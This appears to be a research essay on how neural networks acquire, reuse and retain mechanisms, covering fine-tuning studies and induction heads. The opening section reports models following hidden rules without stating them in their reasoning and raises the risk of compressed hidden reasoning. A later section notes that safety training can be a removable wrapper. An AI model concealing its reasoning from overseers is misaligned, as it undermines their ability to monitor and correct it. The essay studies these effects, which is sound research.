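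The main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues ran a real version of the loan task. They trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters to follow simple hidden rules, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned the rules but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. Training tended to make mentions of the relevant attribute more common if they had accompanied correct answers before training, and less common if they had accompanied wrong ones. This supports Biddulph's account of how text spreads, but not the claim that the text later becomes useless.

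To test that claim, Arditi forced the trained model to answer immediately. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning, 73.6% without it, and 81.3% without it when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliarity of answering immediately. That may be right, but nobody tested it. If guessing scores 50%, the model lost between 37% and 52% of its advantage over guessing, which is a large loss if the reasoning does nothing.

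A different experiment has the same weakness but supports the opposite conclusion. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that models such as R1 and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning. Accuracy fell heavily when the models had only the readable parts, even though the rest looks like leftovers. Either the nonsense was useful or removing it disrupted the models in some other way. When the models answered the same question many times, less readable reasoning was no more accurate, which is some evidence that the nonsense wasn't useful.

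Three further experiments could refute Biddulph's account of the loan model:

- **Let the model practise answering immediately.** A few training steps should bring accuracy back to about 99% if unfamiliarity caused the drop. The same practice should not be enough to teach the rule to a model that hasn't yet learned it. If accuracy stays near 80%, the reasoning probably still helps.
- **Delete the reasoning at several checkpoints.** A vestige should matter more early in training than late. If deleting the text never mattered, it is a by-product or an accident, and if deletion matters more and more, the model has come to depend on the text.
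- **Add a small penalty for length.** This would do for useless text what weight decay does for useless weights. The text should shrink while accuracy stays the same.

A commenter on the post guessed that a length penalty would eliminate most vestigial reasoning, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. He advises against using one in ordinary training because it might encourage models to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. That possibility also complicates the experiment. If the text gets shorter and accuracy stays the same, the missing words could have been useless, or the remaining words could now carry more of the reasoning. Researchers would also need to delete the shortened text and check whether the model can still answer.

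## Reuse of pretrained mechanisms in fine-tuning and across tasks

A structure that has no use at first may acquire one later. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris and a false scrotum that look almost exactly like a male's organs. When two clan members meet, each lifts a hind leg and lets the other sniff these organs for 10 to 15 seconds. The zoologist Hans Kruuk wrote in 1972 that he could think of no other purpose for them, and inferred that they had evolved for this greeting.

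Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, suggest another explanation, that the female spotted hyena's enlarged clitoris and fused labia may have begun as a by-product of hormones called androgens and acquired their use in greetings later. Female spotted hyenas are bigger than the males and dominate them, and androgens often cause both traits in mammals. High androgen levels also enlarge the clitoris and fuse the labia. In 1979, two researchers found no difference in androgen levels between male and female spotted hyenas, while females of two related species had much lower levels than males and ordinary genitals.

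Biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present use and for any feature that is useful now. Gould and Vrba proposed reserving the word for the first group and calling other useful features exaptations. They admit that the hyena explanation could also be reversed, with selection for the greeting raising hormone levels and large size following as a by-product. The hormone measurements fit both versions because they don't show which use came first.

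To show that something is an exaptation, you need evidence of three things:

- **An earlier role, or none.** The bones of a young mammal's skull have gaps between them that help it through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, although they only have to break out of an egg.
- **A different role now.** The gaps do help mammals to be born.
- **Continuity.** The later part has to be the earlier one, or a descendant of it. A protein that helps mammals make milk sugar has an amino acid sequence similar enough to that of lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria, to show that the two are related. It probably evolved from a spare copy of the lysozyme gene.

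Selection usually modifies an exaptation for its new use. If feathers first kept dinosaurs warm, they were exaptations for flight, but selection then reshaped them for flying. Gould and Vrba call such later changes secondary adaptations.

The blog post *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that a change of function doesn't need a new word. Penguins' wings, for instance, are older structures that selection modified for swimming. This objection is reasonable in biology, where a wing's use and shape may change together over millions of years. But developers usually switch a neural network from one stage of training to another at a known step, so it is much easier to tell which stage produced a mechanism.

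### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert having fun at school and Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model has to predict "Matthew". Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then reduce the mover heads' attention to "Robert", and the mover heads copy the remaining name.

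In the other task, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the pencil's colour. Heads again detect the repeated word, "pencil", and mover heads again copy the answer. But here a group called content gatherer heads steers the mover heads' attention towards the right word, rather than away from wrong ones.

Of the 32 heads that belong to at least one of the circuits, 25 belong to both. Two sets the size of these circuits, picked at random from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The exact overlap depends on how important a head must be to count as part of a circuit, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no perfect way to measure the overlap. By contrast, they cite a circuit for comparing numbers in the smaller GPT-2 that has almost nothing in common with the name circuit.

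GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, which made the model slightly worse. Merullo and colleagues intervened on these heads and on a fourth, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, forcing all four to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

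The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task, so the connection between the two kinds of head works in both tasks.

However, this isn't evidence of exaptation. GPT-2 learned from a mixture of web text, and the comparison doesn't show whether either use came first. The mover heads also do the same job in both tasks, copying a word from earlier in the text.

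Other circuits may not behave this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the name circuit needed extra connections when the prompts changed, and cautions against assuming that a mechanism will or won't be reused in a new setting. In its own experiments, heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect when the prompts were in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes or no, so they may share only the final step of producing that answer.

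### Comparing a network before and after

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on new data, usually a much smaller set. The order of events is then known, and researchers can examine the same head or neuron in both versions. There are three main possibilities:

| Outcome | In the pretrained network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same job | The part already does the job | It does the job better or more often |
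| New job | The part does something else, or nothing | It does the new job |
| New part | No circuit or direction does anything similar | Training has formed one |

A mechanism counts as an exaptation only if it is an existing part with a new function. Fine-tuning normally adds no heads or neurons, so a "new part" here means a new arrangement of weights.

One way to tell these apart is to copy activations from the fine-tuned network into the pretrained one. You run the same prompt through both networks, record the output of a head in the fine-tuned network, and substitute it for the output of the corresponding head in the pretrained network. If the pretrained network now performs as well as the fine-tuned one, the improvement passes through that head, and the two networks must represent the information in compatible ways. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the head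 might be irrelevant or fine-tuning might have changed how it represents the information.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to study how models keep track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to name what is in one of them. Llama-7B is right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic data unrelated to boxes are right 82% of the time.

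In Llama, 72 attention heads can name the object in a given box as well as the whole model can. They find that box's position in the list, pass the position on, and fetch the object found there. In a test of this explanation, copying the position heads' activity from a prompt about the third box into a different prompt about its first box tended to make the model name the third object in the second prompt.

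The same 72 heads do the same jobs in the fine-tuned models. On their own they reach 72% to 73% accuracy, which is better than the original Llama with all of its heads. Moving the output of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. This improvement may have arisen before the fetching heads, since they carry the answer and would pass on any earlier gain. Moving the output of the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably, so the fine-tuned models seem to encode positions better too.

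So these 72 heads do the same job more effectively. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. The paper describes fine-tuning as inserting the extra components, but those heads were already in Llama. If they had other jobs there, the roughly 100 extra heads may be exaptations. Ablating them in Llama on a wide range of text would be a good way to test this.

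It is also unclear why arithmetic training improved box tracking. Perhaps arithmetic needs the same kind of lookup, in which case ablating the 72 heads should make the fine-tuned models worse at arithmetic. If it doesn't, the better tracking is a by-product.

### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set the mechanism's original role themselves by training a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

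When the model had rarely practised counting "b" before fine-tuning, it seems to have learned something like a small addition to its old ability to count "a", which the researchers call a wrapper. It did well on new strings only if they followed the same pattern as the fine-tuning strings. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, its ability to count "a" returned and its accuracy on "b" fell.

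In another version, they wrote a program for counting "a" and converted it directly into a transformer's weights. After gentle fine-tuning to count "b", the model still attended to every "a".

This is a small but clear exaptation, because the counter had a known earlier role and the experiments show that the same counter now supplies the answer to a different question. Fine-tuning added the wrapper. But the researchers designed the data to make this shortcut available, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can reuse a part in this way but doesn't measure how often that happens.

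An old ability can also survive without being reused. Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, the share was 56% for the model that had once learned them and 31% for the one that hadn't. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. However, the loss also fell faster during retraining, and to a lower level, in the models that had once written twists.

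The ability to write twists lowered the loss in pretraining but did not help in the fine-tuning that followed, so during fine-tuning it was a vestige. Jain and colleagues emphasise a practical consequence: if safety training only adds a wrapper to a harmful ability, someone who later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose may accidentally remove the wrapper.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

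Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write long chains of thought, or they can use distillation, which fine-tunes the model on text written by a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek used distillation to turn Meta's Llama-3.1-8B into a model that often stops, writes "Wait" and tries another approach.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this backtracking:

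1. They collected 300 chains of thought from the distilled model, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. They ran the same texts through the original Llama and recorded the activity in its tenth layer 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.
3. They subtracted the average activity over the texts, which left a single direction.
4. They added this direction to each model's activity as it wrote.

Adding the direction made the distilled model backtrack much more often. It worked about as well as a direction calculated from the distilled model's own activity, and the two were similar, with a cosine of 0.74 (1 means identical). Neither made the original Llama backtrack. The first direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract than that word.

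Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a direction that already existed. They have good evidence that the direction predates fine-tuning and good evidence for its present role, but they did not identify what it did in the original Llama. It might represent doubt, for example, which would help a model predict how a hesitant writer continues. Removing the direction from Llama and checking which predictions get worse would test this.

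The claim that its role changed also depends on measuring backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". They had checked this measure against human judgements of reasoning text, but a model without reasoning training might backtrack using different words, which the count would miss.

The direction is at most part of the mechanism. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where the model does. Random noise also produced some extra backtracking, though less than the direction did. I would call it a probable exaptation, but the evidence comes from a study of one model.

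### Steering the original model

If fine-tuning mostly reuses what was already there, it should be possible to make the original model reason well without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of original and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences each reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a direction in activation space that pushes the original model towards writing that kind of sentence.

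The original model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add. The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

(steered − original) / (reasoning − original)

These are the results for five of the pairs on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

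| Reasoning model | Training | Original | Steered | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

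Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, although their results average only 8% without QwQ-32B. The three models with 32 billion parameters all started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from their later training.

Steering affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the reinforcement learning pairs. In two of those pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random directions made the original model worse.

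Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, those abilities keep their original function and only their timing improves, which isn't exaptation. I think the paper's title overstates the result, because the steered base model depends on an already trained reasoning model at every step. If the reasoning model triggers a check exactly when the last step is wrong, it has already done some of the reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that the base model could detect the error itself.

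Steering closed almost none of the gap for R1-Distill-8B, the model Ward and colleagues studied. This is compatible with their finding that part of the model's backtracking mechanism was already in Llama, because a new circuit can use an old direction. Llama had the direction but didn't backtrack in response to it, so fine-tuning must have formed or strengthened whatever turns the direction into backtracking. The direction would then be an exaptation, and the circuit downstream of it would be at least partly new. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have failed to find the right directions for the distilled models.

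### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached the question through the models' answers. They gave each model k attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability q on each attempt, it solves the problem within k attempts with probability

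1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the original solves 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50% and the original almost 100%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. A check by hand found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one original model solved, so the original models were not just guessing. A distilled model did better than its original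 model at every number of attempts.

This agrees with the steering results but is open to dispute. Any language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so whether an ability "already exists" depends on how many attempts you allow. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually put the trained models ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can go beyond the original model if the problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. To refute Yue and colleagues by their own measure, a trained model would have to stay ahead even when k, the number of attempts, is large.

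Settling this dispute wouldn't tell us which parts the models reuse. The black heron of Africa shades shallow water with its wings, which helps it see fish. Gould and Vrba report that its wings don't seem to differ from those of close relatives that don't hunt this way, so the heron has a new ability with an old part. Reinforcement learning could likewise produce new abilities by combining old mechanisms. It could also produce the same answers as before using new mechanisms. To find out, researchers have to compare the networks' internals as well as their answers.

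### What the fine-tuning loss explains

When fine-tuning repurposes an existing mechanism, the fine-tuning loss can explain why the network now uses the mechanism, but not why it exists. Distillation may explain why DeepSeek's model backtracks in response to the direction Ward and colleagues identified. But the direction was in Llama before distillation, so it must have come from Llama's own training or starting weights.

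We can quantify this in the two-output network. After training on output A, the weight w is 1 and output B responds at 0.7. Suppose we now train only B to match the input, in tiny steps, and let both w and the 0.7 weight change. w ends at about 1.13 and the other weight at about 0.88. Training on A explains the first 1.00 of w, and the new loss explains the last 0.13, which is a secondary adaptation. Output A is now 13% too large because the network had no spare copy of the unit to modify, whereas the mammals had a spare copy of their lysozyme gene.

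If we had trained on B from the beginning, with w starting at 0, w would have risen to about 0.89. Training on B alone could therefore have produced the hidden unit, although in the fine-tuned network it didn't. A researcher who trained a new network on the fine-tuning task and saw the same structure form could easily conclude, wrongly, that fine-tuning had produced the original.

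## A worked assessment: induction heads

Researchers often say that language models have induction heads because continuing repeated patterns lowers the loss. This claim is a good example for applying the tests in order, because researchers have ablated these heads, compared them with a known optimum and interfered with how they form.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens "Mrs Durs ley met Mrs Durs", and the model has to predict the next one. Two attention heads in different layers can do it:

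1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "ley" then records that it came after "Durs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token, the second "Durs". This query matches the key at "ley", which contains the record of "Durs".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position and makes it more likely as the next token.

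The rule works for any tokens, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. On the second pass, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. Training data rarely contains repeated random sequences, so in Sober's terms there was probably only selection *of* the ability to continue them. If there was selection *for* anything, it was for continuing the repetitions in real text.

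Copying also causes mistakes. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter". As induction heads formed, Olsson and colleagues' models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". So the heads lower the loss only if the gains from copying outweigh such errors. There are many chances for such gains. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that about 32% of the tokens in its training text completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same context window.

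### Do they lower the loss now?

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models during training. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

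"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports a test of a design in which each key could mix in the previous token, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they did without it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. It treats similar results in small models with feed-forward blocks as only suggesting that the heads play a main role in in-context learning. The study included no ablations of its largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, and each model was trained once. The paper also notes that models might learn to combine layers in general at the stage of training when induction heads form, which would produce these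 heads and other mechanisms together.

Most people, however, use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for this too. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average activity on prompts for a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

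The two groups of heads barely overlap, but heads in each group tend to score fairly high on the other group's measure. Ablating the top induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other role. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt accuracy a lot, and the gap grew with model size, up to 7 billion parameters.

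This result corrects the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't show that these heads no longer lower the loss. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

That measure misses damage that affects early and late tokens equally. If ablation raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.1 and at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.7, the difference stays at 0.4. Şahin and colleagues also found that copying dominates the measure. When they calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement vanished.

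Ablations in other models confirm that induction heads matter for copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

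Induction heads don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M reduced a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. The usual test also misses some of the heads involved. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that some heads stopped passing the test for induction but remained necessary for it, because they had switched to detecting repeated tokens.

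### Is an induction head the best solution?

For most text, nobody knows the best possible prediction. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task where the best prediction can be calculated. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The network had to infer those probabilities from the sequence itself.

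With k possible tokens, the best estimate that token j follows token i is almost exactly

(times j has followed i + 1) / (times anything has followed i + k)

This is the rule for the coin, applied separately to each current token. Take the sequence A B A B B A B A. Each of the first three A's came before a B, so the best estimate that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. Counting single tokens gives 0.5, because A and B are equally common. A head that copied the latest continuation with 99% confidence would do even worse, with an expected loss of 0.93 nats, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.50 for the best estimate.

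The trained networks came close to the best possible loss. Their first layer attended to the previous token, and their second attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as in a solution that Edelman and colleagues built by hand. The optimum here is therefore a statistical induction head, which averages over earlier matches. The result supports the idea that training finds induction heads where they are the best solution, but real text has many other regularities, and nobody has derived an optimum for it.

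Even here, the optimal solution doesn't explain how the networks reached it. They first gave every token equal probability, then spent a long time relying on counts of single tokens, and only later switched to counts of pairs. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token counts were useless, the networks learned the final solution much faster, even as measured on the original kind of sequence. Counting single tokens lowered the loss but apparently delayed learning the better solution.

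Training also gave the first layer some tendency to look back three or five tokens, in addition to one. Edelman and colleagues call this a by-product, but I think it is closer to a vestige. In a chain that alternates between A and B, the token three places after an A is B, the same as the token one place after it. In a chain that mostly repeats the same token, both are usually A. Looking three back is therefore a weak substitute for looking one back, and it can lower the loss until the better method is in place. Looking two back gives the right answer in the repeating chain but the wrong one in the alternating chain, so it doesn't help on average.

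### Why they form, and why so many

An induction circuit needs several parts, and each is of little use without the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how this circuit forms. They gave small two-layer transformers two pictures of handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then a third picture that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the label of the matching picture. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to almost 100%.

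To find the cause of the delay, they used clamping, which fixes part of the network's activity at a chosen value throughout training while the rest learns. Clamping the first layer to attend perfectly to the previous token left the abrupt rise in place. When they clamped everything needed to find the matching picture, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. By combining clamps, they identified three parts that have to develop together:

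- attending to the previous token and copying its content forward
- matching the current token's query to the right key
- copying the label to the output.

None of the three parts has to be finished before the others start to form. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why learning the parts together is slow. Suppose the parts have strengths a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then pushes a upward with strength (1 − abc)bc. If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If we clamp b and c at 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as strong. Half-built parts still receive a small gradient, so training can assemble the circuit even if no part is much use on its own at first.

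The finished network had more induction heads than the task required. All eight heads in its second layer showed some induction, but the strongest achieved about 98% accuracy alone, and so did the other seven together without it. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly.

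The extra induction heads are probably not by-products, since each had its own weights and could lower the loss while the task was still unsolved. They also can't have developed as protection against dropout, because the training didn't use it. The loss explains why each head moved towards induction, but the task didn't require eight of them.

These experiments show how the circuit forms once copying is useful. To test whether it forms *because* copying is useful, researchers have to remove the benefit. Şahin and colleagues did this in a billion-parameter model with a method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on every token that completes a pair already seen in the context. Those tokens remain in the input, but training doesn't reward the model for predicting them.

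| After 5,000 steps | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Same number of tokens ignored at random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The HAPAX model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The random control rules out the explanation that the model just had less to learn from. *Patterning* (2026) found the same relationship with four seeds per setting. Giving such tokens little weight almost entirely prevented induction heads, while giving them extra weight made the heads form sooner. Models trained with normal weighting usually had one induction head, and those trained with four times the weight often had three.

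These tests are more direct than the data deletions by Chen, Luo and Pan, which mostly changed when the heads formed. But they found that influential examples occur evenly throughout training, and that examples from other periods strengthened the heads just as well. So the sudden onset doesn't require a sudden change in the data, which fits the account in which three parts hold each other back.

One weakness of HAPAX as a test of origin is that it keeps the loss on tokens where copying gives the wrong answer, such as "Mrs Potter". Training therefore penalized incorrect copying without rewarding correct copying. The model seems to have learned to avoid repetition, since it got worse at continuing repeated Wikipedia passages during training. Such a penalty could suppress a by-product too, and it means that the loss of 3.76 overstates the value of copying. A better version would ignore every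 token for which an earlier match suggests a continuation, whether right or wrong.

### Fading and reuse

A mechanism that forms because it lowers the loss may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data that the networks could predict either from the context or from facts stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared and later disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

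Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a small network as this happened. The task was again to label a picture after two labelled examples, but each kind of character now kept the same label throughout training. At first the network found the matching example and copied its label. Later it used a hybrid strategy, relying on the label it had learned in training but still copying it from the prompt.

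The induction heads in the second layer barely changed during the switch. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints had little effect on the network's behavior. The first layer changed instead, as its heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

The two strategies also helped each other, which is why the team borrowed the term "coopetition" from game theory. When trained on data that required in-context learning, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the team supplied second-layer weights from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. Weights from a network that could never use in-context learning also worked, but only if they came from a certain stage of its training. In-context learning therefore formed partly because it was useful and partly because it shared components with the strategy that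 eventually replaced it.

In-context learning also formed because it was faster to learn. When the team continued training a network that had already mastered the hybrid strategy, in-context learning never appeared, although the new data allowed it. The team also made in-context learning permanent by using identical pictures for the example and the question, which made matching easier.

Whether the second-layer heads are exaptations (old parts with a new function) depends on the level of description. They copy a label to the output throughout, so their own function stays the same, but they become part of a different strategy.

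Function-vector heads are a better candidate in language models. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their new role developed. They never saw a head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but also consider that these heads may combine induction with other functions, which would lower their induction scores.

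Şahin and colleagues' results count against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, because function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model. On 34 tasks whose answers can't normally be copied from the prompt, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the right answer, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. These figures come from one seed. The HAPAX model also kept some weak induction heads, so a little induction might still be necessary, even though the usual sudden rise of induction heads is not. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) similarly concludes that in-context learning consists of several abilities that develop on different schedules.

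### Could something else do the job?

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second kind of induction circuit in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends one place further along. In the Dursley example, the earlier head would pass on position 2, where the first "Durs" is, and the induction head would attend to position 3, giving the same result as the first kind of circuit. Olsson and colleagues' own models couldn't use this method because they stored no positions in the residual stream.

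Models with a built-in component for copying develop fewer induction heads of any kind. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes such models with 1.7 billion parameters. They copied better than ordinary models, but in one test they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. As with attention sinks and gates, the heads mostly fail to form when another component can do the same job. This supports the claim that induction heads form in ordinary models because they copy, and it counts against the claim that copying requires induction heads.

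### Four verdicts

The original sentence contains four separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

| Claim | Verdict | Strength | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect:** induction heads change the output | True | Very strong, from ablations in many models | Ablations in the largest current models |
| **Present usefulness:** they lower the loss now | True in small models, and probably true in larger ones | Strong for copying, moderate for the overall loss, weak for few-shot learning above a billion parameters | The change in total loss on training-like text when a large model loses all its induction heads but keeps its function-vector heads |
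| **Origin:** they formed because continuing patterns lowered the loss | Probably true of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain the exact number of heads | Fairly strong, from experiments that removed the benefit | A version that also ignores wrong copies, with several seeds and larger models |
| **Uniqueness:** nothing else would have served as well | False | Strong, since a built-in copying component replaces most of them | A comparison of the two known circuits at equal loss within one design |
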